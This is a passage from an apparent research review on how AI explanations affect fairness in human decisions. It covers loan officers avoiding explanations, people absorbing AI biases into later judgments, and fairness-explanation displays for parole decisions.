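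The differences were highly significant on all eight measures, but this is weak evidence of discrimination. Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference within each pair was greater than zero, which is true of almost any two texts that are not identical. Pairs of explanations for people from the same group would probably also differ significantly, but the study did not include that comparison.

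The signed differences are more informative because they show which group got more. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained about one more distinct reason. Explanations for Muslims contained 1.6 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read. These four differences were significant, out of 25 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one significant difference. The results on religion came from only eight prompts. None of the reported differences for race or age was significant.

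Veldanda also told the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading level.

### From unequal explanations to unequal decisions

None of these studies measured how decision-makers use the explanations. Dai and colleagues illustrate how harm could occur with a hypothetical AI that diagnoses patients partly from irrelevant details, such as the name of the hospital. Its explanations reveal this for men but wrongly list fever and heart rate for women, so doctors correct its mistakes about men and accept those about women. The argument is plausible, but it depends on doctors making good use of faithful explanations. In the biography experiment, highlighting words did not help participants tell right recommendations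 from wrong ones. If good explanations do little to improve people's decisions, replacing them with bad ones may do little harm.

Van den Bulck and colleagues designed their language-model explanations for the person affected by the decision. A rejected applicant who receives a false reason may fail to contest the decision or may try to fix the wrong thing, but the researchers did not test this. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found no existing measure of whether different groups can understand and act on explanations equally well.

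Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation. As the fidelity gap between women and men grew, so did the gap in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. The researchers estimated that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among the 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year, or about one in 300. But they took the officer's chance of deciding correctly from an experiment on a different task. The simulation therefore assumes, rather than tests, that worse explanations lead to worse decisions, and estimates how much harm would result.

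There is a little evidence on how the length of explanations affects real readers. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), crowdworkers classified political news before and after seeing a brief or detailed AI explanation. The format affected how often they changed their answers and their confidence. Final agreement with the AI differed by 7 percentage points between the two formats, which was not significant (p = 0.17). The study did not compare groups of affected people, but it suggests that longer explanations for one group could change how decision-makers respond.

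A direct experiment would keep the applicants and the AI's recommendations the same and vary only the quality of the explanations. Some loan officers would see faithful charts for everyone, and others would see faithful charts for men and less faithful ones for women. A third group would see faithful charts for women and less faithful ones for men, in case the officers' expectations about women and men affected the result. All charts would have the same number of bars, so that no group's explanations looked simpler. The researchers would compare corrective and detrimental overrides for women and men.

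The choice of applicants would largely determine how many decisions the experiment needs. Suppose fidelity for women falls from 95% to 75%, and an unfaithful chart changes the officer's decision one time in ten. Then 20 in 100 women get a worse chart, and decisions change for about 2 in 100. Detecting a 2-point shift in an acceptance rate near 50% would take roughly 9,800 decisions on women in each group of officers. If the researchers used only applicants whose charts differed between the two groups of officers, the shift would be 10 points, and about 400 decisions per group would be enough. They could then multiply the result by a real system's fidelity gap to estimate the effect on women as a whole.

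## Decision-makers who choose not to see the explanation

In most of the experiments so far, participants had no choice about seeing explanations. Loan officers may have one, for example if the software shows a risk score first and gives the reasons only after a click. An officer who earns a bonus when borrowers repay has a motive not to click. If the explanation showed that the AI penalises women, the officer might feel obliged to approve a woman with a bad score and risk the bonus. Not looking, which researchers call wilful ignorance, lets the officer follow the score, protect the bonus and still feel fair.

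### Moral wiggle room

The classic experiment on wilful ignorance, which did not involve AI, comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Participants chose how they and a stranger would be paid. Option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave them $5 each. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

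Other participants knew their own payments but not the stranger's. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both of them. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not, and 86% of those chose A and took the $6. Among participants who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25% chose it.

Someone who simply wanted a good result for the stranger would always click. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or to others. Ignorance gives them "moral wiggle room", an excuse to act selfishly.

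Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies that used the same game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. Rates in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. A larger meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), covered 6,531 participants and found that people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act altruistically when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

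Some people stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. Grossman and Hua note that inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable share of decisions to stay ignorant. Some people may also sincerely believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that someone will be harmed. Spiekermann discusses this possibility but argues that people have a duty to learn the facts when doing so is easy and would help them act better. His main example is racial discrimination.

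### Two borrowers and an optional explanation

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether people avoid AI explanations for the same reason. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan had online participants act as loan officers for a private US lender that issued real $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI rated as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the plan registered in advance, set out to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific and to vary five things:

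| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Participant's bonus | Fixed, or dependent on repayment |
| Access to the explanation | Always shown, never shown or optional |
| Hint about an optional explanation | None, that the AI might use financial factors, or that it might use demographics |
| Content of the explanation | A vague description of the AI; the same plus a SHAP explanation of the financial factors; or the same with race and gender included |
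| Visible difference between the borrowers | Race and gender, or an odd or even phone number |

The fixed bonus was $0.50 and the repayment bonus was $1.00, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the 2026 paper.

Accounts of the loan decision differ. In Chan's first plan for the study (March 2025), participants could split a single loan 90/10 in favour of the low-risk borrower or 50/50. In the September 2025 plan, they either followed the AI and approved one loan, or overrode it and approved both. *Explanations on Mute*, an article about the study from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes one loan, as in the March plan. The abstract of the 2026 paper refers to approving loans, which fits the September plan.

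In both versions, an override meant treating the borrowers equally. Approving both loans gives the high-risk borrower $10,000 and takes nothing from the other, whereas changing a 90/10 split to 50/50 moves $4,000 from one borrower to the other.

### Who skipped the explanation

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants with a repayment bonus were more likely than those with a fixed bonus to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanation. When the offer drew attention to fairness, the repayment-bonus group skipped the explanation more often, by about 10 percentage points. Altiorem reports the difference as 8.8 points.

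There is good evidence that some participants avoided the explanation because of what it might reveal about discrimination. The gap between the two pay groups almost vanished when phone numbers replaced the demographic details, and it shrank when the explanation was presented as purely financial. If participants with a repayment bonus had just wanted to finish quickly, they would also have skipped explanations that had nothing to do with race or gender, and they would not have been keener to see the scores.

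Wilful ignorance for money accounts for only a small share of the cases in which participants skipped the explanation. More than half did not look at it, but the type of bonus changed that share by only about 10 percentage points. The rest of those who skipped it may have been uninterested, in a hurry, or uncomfortable with the subject of race even with no money at stake.

People could also avoid information about race to keep it from influencing them. That seems unlikely here, because the borrowers' profiles already included race and gender, and a repayment bonus would not obviously strengthen this motive. Grossman and Hua describe well-meant ignorance as rare and fragile.

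Participants could also penalize other people for selfish decisions, paying $0.01 for each $1.00 they took from the person's bonus. According to Altiorem, they took an average of 13.3% of earnings from people with a repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered, presumably compared with people who had no chance to find out. Skipping the explanation may therefore ease a loan officer's conscience more than it shields them from other people's blame.

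### Overrides by participants who saw the bias

Participants who saw that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers were more likely to override it. According to Altiorem, the override rate rose by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies an increase from about 18% to 26%. Roughly three in four participants who saw the bias still followed the AI.

The increase in overrides remained when Chan controlled for how accurate participants expected the AI to be. Participants apparently overrode the AI because they objected to its use of race and gender, not because they had come to think its predictions were wrong. In the biography experiment, gendered words also prompted more overrides.

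Chan's result is evidence that explanations can help disadvantaged groups. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, participants accepted fewer women when they saw a bar for gender. Differences between the two tasks could explain the contrasting results. Chan's participants compared two borrowers directly, which makes unequal treatment hard to miss, and they had an obvious way to treat both the same. Participants in the other experiment judged one borrower at a time and had no such option.

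The overrides made the treatment of the two borrowers more equal, but they did not necessarily correct mistakes by the AI. The AI's recommendation maximised profit, so the borrower it rated as high-risk may have been less likely to repay. A lender that cares only about repayment could regard the extra overrides as mistakes, while someone who thinks that race should not count against a borrower, even when it predicts default, would regard them as a success.

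### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Some people may skip an explanation because they don't realise that it would help them. In *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), Chan tested this in a separate experiment without a conflict between fairness and profit. Participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan, and accurate predictions improved their chance of a bonus. The applicant had a two-year gap in employment, and the AI had labelled them high-risk.

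Participants stated the most they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the label. In the standard method Chan used, the computer then drew a random price, and participants bought the explanation at that price if it was no higher than the amount they had stated. Since the stated amount didn't affect the price, participants had no reason to understate what the explanation was worth to them.

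Participants then read a private note saying that the applicant had spent the two-year employment gap on an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. The label was therefore unreliable if the gap was the main reason for it, but the note made little difference if the main reason was something else. Participants needed the explanation to know which was true, so the note should have made the explanation more valuable to them.

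An invented example shows by how much. Suppose the main reason is equally likely to be the gap or a large debt, and that without the note the applicant has a 70% chance of defaulting either way. Predicting default is then right 70% of the time, and the explanation can't improve on that. Now suppose the note cuts the risk of default to 20% if the main reason was the gap, but leaves it at 70% if it was the debt.

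| What the participant knows | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | Default | 70% |
| The label and the explanation | Default | 70% |
| The label and the note | Repayment | 55% |
| The label, the note and the explanation | Repayment if the gap was the main reason, default if it was the debt | 75% |

Without the note, the explanation is worth nothing for the prediction. With the note, it raises the chance of being right by 20 points.

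Real participants did the opposite, and were willing to pay 25.6% less after reading the note. They may have felt that they already knew enough about the gap, although the note could not show whether the AI had relied on that gap. When a short tutorial explained the two cases, the amount participants were willing to pay rose by 23.7% instead.

Everyone stated an amount before reading the note and again afterwards, so fading curiosity could account for part of the fall. Fading curiosity cannot explain why the amount rose among participants given the tutorial, because they followed the same order. However, the tutorial may have led them to think they ought to pay more.

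The finding complicates the argument that explanations help people combine their own knowledge with the AI's. A loan officer may know that a woman's employment gap was for childcare and that she has since returned to a steady job. If the officer thinks knowing this is enough, they may not check the explanation to see whether the gap caused her bad score, and may follow a recommendation they had good reason to override. If women have more such gaps than men, this mistake would lead to more wrongful refusals of women. Chan's experiment did not test for differences between groups.

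### Optional or mandatory display

The effect of making an explanation optional depends on who skips it. Suppose an AI rates 1,000 women as high-risk partly because of their gender, and seeing this raises the rate at which loan officers override the AI by 7.4 percentage points, as in Chan's experiment. If every officer sees the explanation, 74 more women get loans. If it is optional and officers open it in 45% of cases, about 33 more do, assuming the officers who open it react as the others would have.

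It would be lower if officers avoided the explanation because they would feel bound to act on it, and higher if those who skipped it would have ignored the bias anyway. In the original wiggle-room experiment, 75% of participants who looked and found a conflict chose the fair option, almost the same as the 74% who did so when everyone knew the payments. If the people who stayed ignorant would all have been selfish anyway, those who looked should have been noticeably fairer than average. The comparison involves few people, but it suggests that many who avoided the information would have acted on it.

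The design of the screen also affects whether decision-makers see the explanation. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose whether to see the information, and fell further when they saw it unless they opted out. A lender could display the explanation automatically and let loan officers close it. This may not work, since other studies found high levels of ignorance even when people had to choose it actively.

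Asking loan officers whether they want explanations is a poor way to predict whether they will use them. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out that users tend to say yes when offered a particular explanation, because accepting seems to have no downside. Records of how often officers open the explanations would be more informative.

Requiring an explanation to be displayed does not ensure that people read it. An officer who has to see a chart can still glance past the bar for gender. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that this was wrong.

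Making an explanation mandatory also spreads any harm it does, such as the drop in women's acceptance rate that Goyal and colleagues found. A lender would need evidence that its particular explanation leads to fairer decisions before requiring every officer to view it.

### Pay and time pressure

How participants were paid may also help explain why studies of mandatory explanations had such different results. In the Airbnb experiment, where explanations led to lower bids for Black hosts, participants had a financial reason to use the information about race. Participants paid a fixed bonus might have reacted differently, but the experiment had no such group.

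Information about how an algorithm works may not overcome such a motive. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues studied people who could cheat by delegating a task to an algorithm. Showing them which of their inputs caused which behaviour did not reduce cheating, but describing the options in moral language did.

A lender could pay its officers a fixed salary to remove their financial motive to avoid explanations. But officers might then consider risk less carefully, since Chan's participants with a fixed bonus were less likely to look at the AI's predictions. The lender could also keep the repayment bonus but have a colleague without one read the explanations and question suspicious refusals. Workload matters too, because Grossman and Hua report that time pressure makes wilful ignorance more common.

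### How far the results apply to real loan officers

Chan's main experiment had more serious consequences than most studies of AI explanations, because real borrowers could receive loans. But participants knew that the lender would act only on randomly selected responses. They also had little at stake themselves, since at most a dollar depended on repayment.

A professional's bonus can be far larger than a study participant's. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when acting fairly costs them less, so a larger bonus might lead to more avoidance. But a loan officer could also lose their job and may have to justify decisions to a manager, which might discourage avoidance. If the software records who opened the explanation, choosing not to open it could be used as evidence against them.

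Loan officers also use the same system many times, while Chan's participants each made only one loan decision. An officer who has learned from a few explanations that the AI marks women down will still know this after skipping the next one. But an officer who never opens an explanation could decide on loans for years without finding out.

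## What people carry into later decisions made without AI

A loan officer who sees a long red bar for gender on one file after another may learn that the AI penalises women, but may also conclude that women are worse borrowers. That belief could affect later decisions made without AI, such as whether to extend a woman's overdraft.

People can pick up a bias from an AI's recommendations alone. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to judge whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but was always wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells. In one experiment, participants misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples with the AI's help and 0.7 without it. In another, with 199 participants,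 those who had used the AI went on to make the same errors when they classified 25 samples without it.

The tissue samples differed in only one respect, so participants could easily work out what the AI was responding to. A loan application contains many facts, and a feature-based explanation shows which of them mattered, while the label "high risk" does not. A loan officer may therefore learn things from an explanation that they could not learn from the label alone.

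### An investment game

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested this in *Expl(AI)ned* with 607 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant repeatedly decided whether to invest 10 units of money, each time with a different borrower who also started with 10 units.

| What happens | Participant ends with | Borrower ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The participant keeps the money | 10 | 10 |
| The participant invests and the borrower repays | 20 | 20 |
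| The participant invests and the borrower does not repay | 0 | 30 |

Participants would have earned the most on average by investing whenever the chance of repayment was above 50%. The borrowers were people from an earlier study who had already decided whether they would repay. Bauer and colleagues showed participants ten facts about each borrower: five personality traits, such as agreeableness, plus competitiveness, patience, gender, whether the person had younger siblings, and whether they had older siblings.

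Participants first judged ten borrowers on their own. They then judged 20 new borrowers with the help of an AI that predicted repayment. LIME explanations also showed 301 participants a green or red bar for each fact, while the other 306 saw only the prediction. Finally, everyone judged the original ten borrowers again without help, and nobody told them that these were the same people. They learned the results only at the end.

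To find out what participants had learned, the researchers estimated how strongly each trait affected the probability that they would invest. While the explanations were on the screen, they increased the weight participants gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 95%, two traits the AI relied on heavily. The explanations also reduced the weight of agreeableness by 45%. Participants had treated agreeableness as the most important trait, but it hardly affected the AI's predictions.

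Only some of these changes lasted. In the final ten decisions, the weight of competitiveness was still up by 149% and the weight of patience by 59%, but agreeableness had returned to its original importance. Participants already thought that competitive people were less likely to repay, and they kept the lesson that fit this belief but dropped the one that contradicted their belief in agreeableness. Predictions without explanations caused no significant lasting change in the weight of any trait.

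The effect on highly competitive borrowers resembles discrimination against a group. The last column below gives their parity ratio, with the other borrowers as the advantaged group:

| Decisions without AI | Highly competitive borrowers | Other borrowers | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, before using the AI | 56.3% | 69.5% | 0.81 |
| After unexplained predictions | 54.7% | 67.6% | 0.81 |
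| After explained predictions | 44.7% | 68.2% | 0.66 |

Highly competitive borrowers did little to deserve this, since 77% of them repaid, compared with 80% of the others. But the game had only 50 borrowers, and competitiveness may have predicted repayment better in the 1,054 records used to train the AI.

Participants who had seen explanations also earned less. In the final round, they made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions, although the two groups had started level. This is partly because about 78% of borrowers repaid. Someone who invested every time would have done better than either the participants or the AI, which was right in about 69% of cases, so learning to be more suspicious was likely to cost people money.

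People can also carry useful lessons into later decisions. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices diagnosed cancer in 15 cases with AI help and then in 15 without it. In the later cases, their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than that of novices who had never used the AI (p = 0.010). A third group, which had received less informative help, did not show this improvement.

Competitiveness is not a protected feature. Gender was among the ten facts, but Bauer and colleagues drew no conclusions about it because only one of the two groups gave it significant weight at the start. Their experiment shows how an explanation could teach people to discriminate, but it does not establish that participants learned to do so by gender.

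### Why some lessons stick

In a second experiment, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly among 153 property professionals with an average of almost 14 years in the industry. The professionals estimated the asking price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after a round of eight estimates, the professionals used sliders to state how many euros each characteristic added to or subtracted from the price. During that round, they had either no help, an AI's price prediction, or a prediction with SHAP values in euros.

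The professionals' stated beliefs changed by an average of €166 without help, €165 with predictions and €299 with explanations. Bauer and colleagues described a person's later belief as a mixture:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

The value of *a* ranges from 0 for someone who adopts the explanation completely to 1 for someone who ignores it. The explanations shifted about a quarter of the weight from earlier beliefs to the SHAP values. If a professional thought that a balcony added €200 and the explanation put it at €600, the professional's estimate would move to about €300.

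How far someone moved depended on whether the explanation agreed with them about the direction of the effect, and on how confident they had been. These are the estimated weights that the professionals gave to the SHAP values:

| Confidence in the earlier belief | Explanation conflicts with it | Explanation confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference is significant only for confident beliefs. It is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports existing beliefs. The estimates come from only the 59 people who saw explanations, but they are consistent with what happened to agreeableness in the investment game.

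Confirmation bias could keep decision-makers from agreeing even when they see the same explanations. Suppose one loan officer is confident that women's risk of default is 4 points higher than men's, and another is equally confident that it is 4 points lower. An AI's explanations then indicate that it is 10 points higher. If both officers gave the explanations a weight of 0.3, their estimates would become 5.8 and 0.2 points higher, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to 5.6. With the weights in the table, the estimates become 6.7 points higher and 1.9 points lower. The gap grows to 8.6 points, so a woman's chance of a loan would depend slightly more on which officer received her application.

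Bauer and colleagues describe a similar danger in hiring, where recruiters who already consider women less productive would take a negative bar for gender as proof. They suggest that companies could show explanations of sensitive features only to developers. Recruiters would then not see that apparent proof, but they also couldn't see when the AI directly discriminates. In an earlier version of the paper, Bauer and colleagues (2021) also reported that changes in people's beliefs depended on how accurate they thought the AI was, so a recruiter who distrusts the AI may learn less from its explanations.

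### From one market to another

At the end of the experiment, each professional priced one more flat, this time without help. The flat was in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, and the AI had no data from there. In the AI's explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters had added about €652 per square metre and a low share had subtracted about €613.

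| Earlier help | Estimate with few Green voters | Estimate with many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

Professionals who had seen explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne applied what they had learned to Chemnitz, where they had no reason to think it was true. The gap between their estimates for districts with many and few Green voters was more than twice as large as the explanations had suggested for the first two cities. The size of this gap is uncertain because each person priced only one flat in Chemnitz, and the evidence is weaker for districts with many Green voters (p < 0.1) than for those with few (p < 0.05). The estimates were not significantly less accurate overall.

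This kind of spillover could carry a proxy bias into new decisions. A loan officer might learn from a mortgage model to see applicants from certain postcodes as risky, and then turn down small businesses there. If most residents of those postcodes are Black, the officer would be spreading a racial bias to business loans, where an audit of the mortgage model would not detect it.

### Hiring after biased recommendations

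Unlike the studies by Bauer and colleagues, *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested for discrimination against a protected group, using simulated hiring decisions. Participants chose between two candidates 60 times: 20 alone, 20 with AI recommendations, and 20 alone again. They saw each candidate's scores for experience, references, soft skills and education, and an AI-generated photo that revealed the candidate's gender.

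In each set of 20 pairs, 14 consisted of a man and a woman. For these pairs, the supposed AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Half of the groups also received a counterfactual explanation, such as a statement that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if that candidate's education score had been higher.

These explanations were false because gender alone determined the recommendation in mixed pairs, and a better score would not have changed it. The researchers used this simple rule to control what participants saw, but the result resembles fairwashing.

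Kuhl and Bush analysed 294 of 363 participants after excluding those who answered carelessly or inconsistently. Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the two candidates had comparable qualifications. Explanations did not significantly change this rate (p = 0.12) or participants' trust in the AI. When asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool, only eight participants mentioned any systematic bias. Another 51 tried to guess the AI's rule, suggesting for example that it favoured education or the candidate on the left. A few more may have noticed bias, because the question was optional and about a third of participants wrote nothing of substance.

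The surprising result came after the AI was gone. Kuhl and Bush measured how participants' preferences had changed:

bias shift = preference for men after using the AI − preference for men before

Participants who had used the AI without explanations shifted toward its bias, so those whose AI had favoured men chose men more often than before. Those who had seen explanations shifted in the opposite direction. This happened whether the AI had favoured men or women.

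### How strong is the evidence for a reversal?

There is good evidence that explanations changed what participants carried into later decisions (p = 0.003). The evidence that explanations reversed the bias, rather than just preventing people from adopting it, is weaker. A rough calculation from the published tests suggests that only one of the two shifts (towards the AI's bias without explanations, and away from it with them) would be significant if tested separately.

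The measure is also very noisy. Kuhl and Bush counted only mixed pairs in which both candidates had the same total score, so that qualifications could not explain a choice. Only 130 participants saw such a pair both before and after using the AI. The published spread of the scores implies that about one mixed pair in 12 had equal scores, so for most of the 130, the bias shift probably depends on one or two choices before using the AI and one or two after. A measure this noisy can detect only large effects, so the true shifts are probably smaller than the measured ones.

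Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations caused reactance, the resistance people show when they feel someone is steering them. Participants might have sensed the bias without being able to name it. Alternatively, the explanations may have lost credibility because they cited one weak score of the rejected candidate when participants could see that the candidate's other scores made up for it. Participants might then have come to see such candidates as underrated without connecting this to gender. The experiment did not test either account.

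### Why the Airbnb bidders showed no lasting effect

The Airbnb bidders carried no measurable bias into their later bids. Wang and colleagues thought this might be due to the lack of feedback or the small number of listings, but a comparison with the other studies casts doubt on both reasons.

| Study | Decisions with AI | What participants could see | Later decisions without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
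| Wang and colleagues, Airbnb bids | 10 | Price predictions, with or without SHAP | No significant difference in disparity |
| Bauer and colleagues, investments | 20 | Repayment predictions, with or without LIME | Weights changed only after explanations |
| Bauer and colleagues, property prices | 8 | Price predictions, with or without SHAP | Beliefs changed more after explanations |
| Kuhl and Bush, hiring | 20 | Recommendations, with or without counterfactuals | Towards the AI's bias without explanations, away from it with them |
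| Vicente and Matute, tissue samples | 60 | Recommendations only | Participants repeated the AI's errors |

Bauer and colleagues gave no feedback between decisions in either of their studies, yet participants learned from the explanations. The property professionals changed their beliefs after eight estimates, but they had only three characteristics to follow and saw the effect of each in euros. The Airbnb bidders saw 21 facts in different shades of red and blue, so ten listings may have been too few for this more complex task.

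How closely people read the explanations might account for the difference. The type of explanation does not account for it by itself, since the bidders and the property professionals both saw SHAP values. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants were especially likely to skim explanations when the AI's suggestion matched their own view. A bidder who thought the predicted price looked about right may have paid little attention to the colour behind the host's race.

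Confirmation bias may explain more specifically why the effect did not last. Participants who bid without any AI treated Black and White hosts about equally, so the explanations did not confirm a belief that had already shaped their bids. Like the investors responding to agreeableness, the bidders seem to have used what they learned from the AI's explanations only while they could see them. If this is right, the same explanations could have a lasting effect on people who already believe that Black hosts should charge less.

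Participants in the hiring experiment changed their later choices although almost none reported noticing the bias. This gives little support to another possibility, that people reject a lesson once they recognise it as racial bias. Knowing that an AI makes mistakes seems to offer some protection. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the tissue task with warnings. Participants acquired less of the AI's bias when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it still made more mistakes than those who had no AI.

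The Airbnb experiment may have missed a small effect. In the second phase, participants bid on different listings drawn at random from a larger pool, which made their bids harder to compare.

### Correction or new unfairness

Whether a reversal makes decisions fairer depends on where people start. Suppose a manager chooses the man in 60% of pairs of equally qualified candidates. After the manager uses an AI that favours men and explains its output, that rate falls by 10 points to 50%, which removes the bias. A colleague who starts at 50% and shifts by the same amount then chooses the man 40% of the time, which is a new bias against men. Kuhl and Bush published tests of the shifts, but we cannot tell these two cases apart from the shift alone.

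The second manager's choices might compensate for the AI's bias in the totals, but not for the people it affected. Suppose the manager followed the AI and chose 70 men and 30 women in 100 equal pairs, then chose 40 men and 60 women in the next 100. The totals would be 110 men and 90 women, compared with 120 and 80 if the manager had gone back to choosing equally. However, the later choices benefit different women from those the AI disadvantaged, at the expense of men who did not gain from its bias.

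A reversal is also a poor correction because nobody controls its size or direction. Participants who had used an AI that favoured women later shifted towards men. An employer that introduced such a system to help women could make its managers less willing to hire women when they decide without it. Kuhl and Bush warn that explanations may replace one bias with another.

### What longer studies would need to measure

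All of these experiments tested people soon after they used the AI. A longer study would need to test them again after days and months, and measure bias more precisely than the hiring experiment did. If each participant judged 20 equally qualified mixed pairs before using the AI and 20 after, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference between two groups' shifts. If they judged only one or two pairs each time, the study would need about 500 people per group. These figures assume that participants' shifts differ only by chance, so a real study would need more people.

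The study should report the final level of bias as well as the shift, and include one group that never used an AI and another that used an unbiased one. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether participants ended up fairer than they would have been without the biased system.

Feedback would also have to be realistic. Bauer and colleagues point out that in practice, feedback on many decisions comes late or only for some cases. A loan officer who learned from an explanation to distrust women would refuse more of them, including many who would have repaid, and would never see the evidence that this distrust was mistaken. A study that revealed every outcome could therefore make false beliefs seem easier to correct than they are.

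Few loan officers will lose their AI system altogether, so it would be more useful to follow officers who keep using one for some decisions but not for related ones, and to compare how they treat women and men in both kinds of decision.

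## Explanations designed to make decisions fairer

A fairness explanation shows how differently an AI treats two groups and which inputs contribute to the difference. The charts in the earlier experiments showed why an AI had reached a recommendation, and readers had to judge for themselves whether the reasons were fair. A fairness explanation resembles the bias disclosure in the loan experiment, but it appears beside every recommendation and breaks the bias down by input.

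### What the display computes

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, designed such a display for parole decisions. It uses the AI's positive predictive value (PPV), which here means the share of people who reoffended among those the AI would have refused parole. The bias score is the gap between two groups:

bias score = PPV for the majority − PPV for the minority

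Suppose that, in past cases with known outcomes, the AI recommends denying parole to 100 White and 100 Black candidates. If 70 of the White candidates and 50 of the Black candidates reoffended, the score is 20 points, which means the AI's recommendations to deny parole are wrong more often for Black candidates.

To measure how much an input contributes, a program shuffles that input's values among the candidates. For example, each candidate might get someone else's number of prior crimes. The program then reruns the model and recalculates the score, and it repeats the whole process several times.

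contribution of an input = bias score − average score after shuffling that input

If shuffling prior crimes reduces the average score to 8 points, that input contributes 12 of the 20.

The decision-maker sees a chart with a red dotted line for the overall bias and a horizontal bar for each input. An interactive note explains the practical effect of each bar. Test users struggled with these notes, so the researchers added a short introductory video.

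The score describes the model as a whole, so a parole officer who learns that the model has a 20-point bias against Black candidates still doesn't know whether its recommendation about a particular candidate is wrong.

The chart can also miss a bias that another measure would reveal. Suppose there are 200 Black and 200 White candidates, and half of each group would reoffend. The AI recommends denying parole to 90 Black candidates, 30 of whom would not reoffend, and to 30 White candidates, 10 of whom would not reoffend. The PPV is 67% for both groups, so the chart shows no bias, although the AI wrongly recommends denying parole to three times as many Black candidates as White candidates.

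### Parole decisions on a balanced sample

Daish and colleagues tested the display on profiles based on the COMPAS data about reoffending. They took equal numbers of Black and White men and women who had and had not reoffended, then copied each person's criminal history and outcome to the other three groups. For example, a 39-year-old White woman charged with battery had no earlier crimes and did not reoffend. They gave the same history to a White man, a Black woman and a Black man, with new names and ages. Each profile also had a photo from a public collection.

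Race and sex therefore did not predict reoffending in the sample, so, unlike in the loan experiment, participants could not improve their accuracy by treating one group worse.

The 48 participants were non-experts from the United States, with 12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 White men and 12 White women. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and fairness explanations about ethnic bias. The order of these conditions varied.

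The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, making half of them wrong in every group, and generated the explanations from random numbers. Half of the charts showed a high bias and half a low one.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between how they treated the two races and the two sexes. They ignored which group did better, so that opposite biases in different participants would not cancel out. These were the average gaps, in percentage points:

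| Gap | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and fairness explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Parole denied, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Parole denied, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Parole wrongly denied, by race | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Parole wrongly denied, by sex | 29.2 | 22.9 | 12.9 |

All six differences between conditions were significant after correction for multiple tests. Only one of four further gaps differed significantly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

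### What the explanation added

Balanced advice can narrow a gap between groups even without explanations, so the gains over unaided decisions may not come from the explanations. Suppose someone working alone denies parole to 60% of Black candidates and 40% of White ones, while the advice recommends denying it to 50% of each group. If they copy the advice in half of all cases, their denial rates become 55% and 45%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 10.

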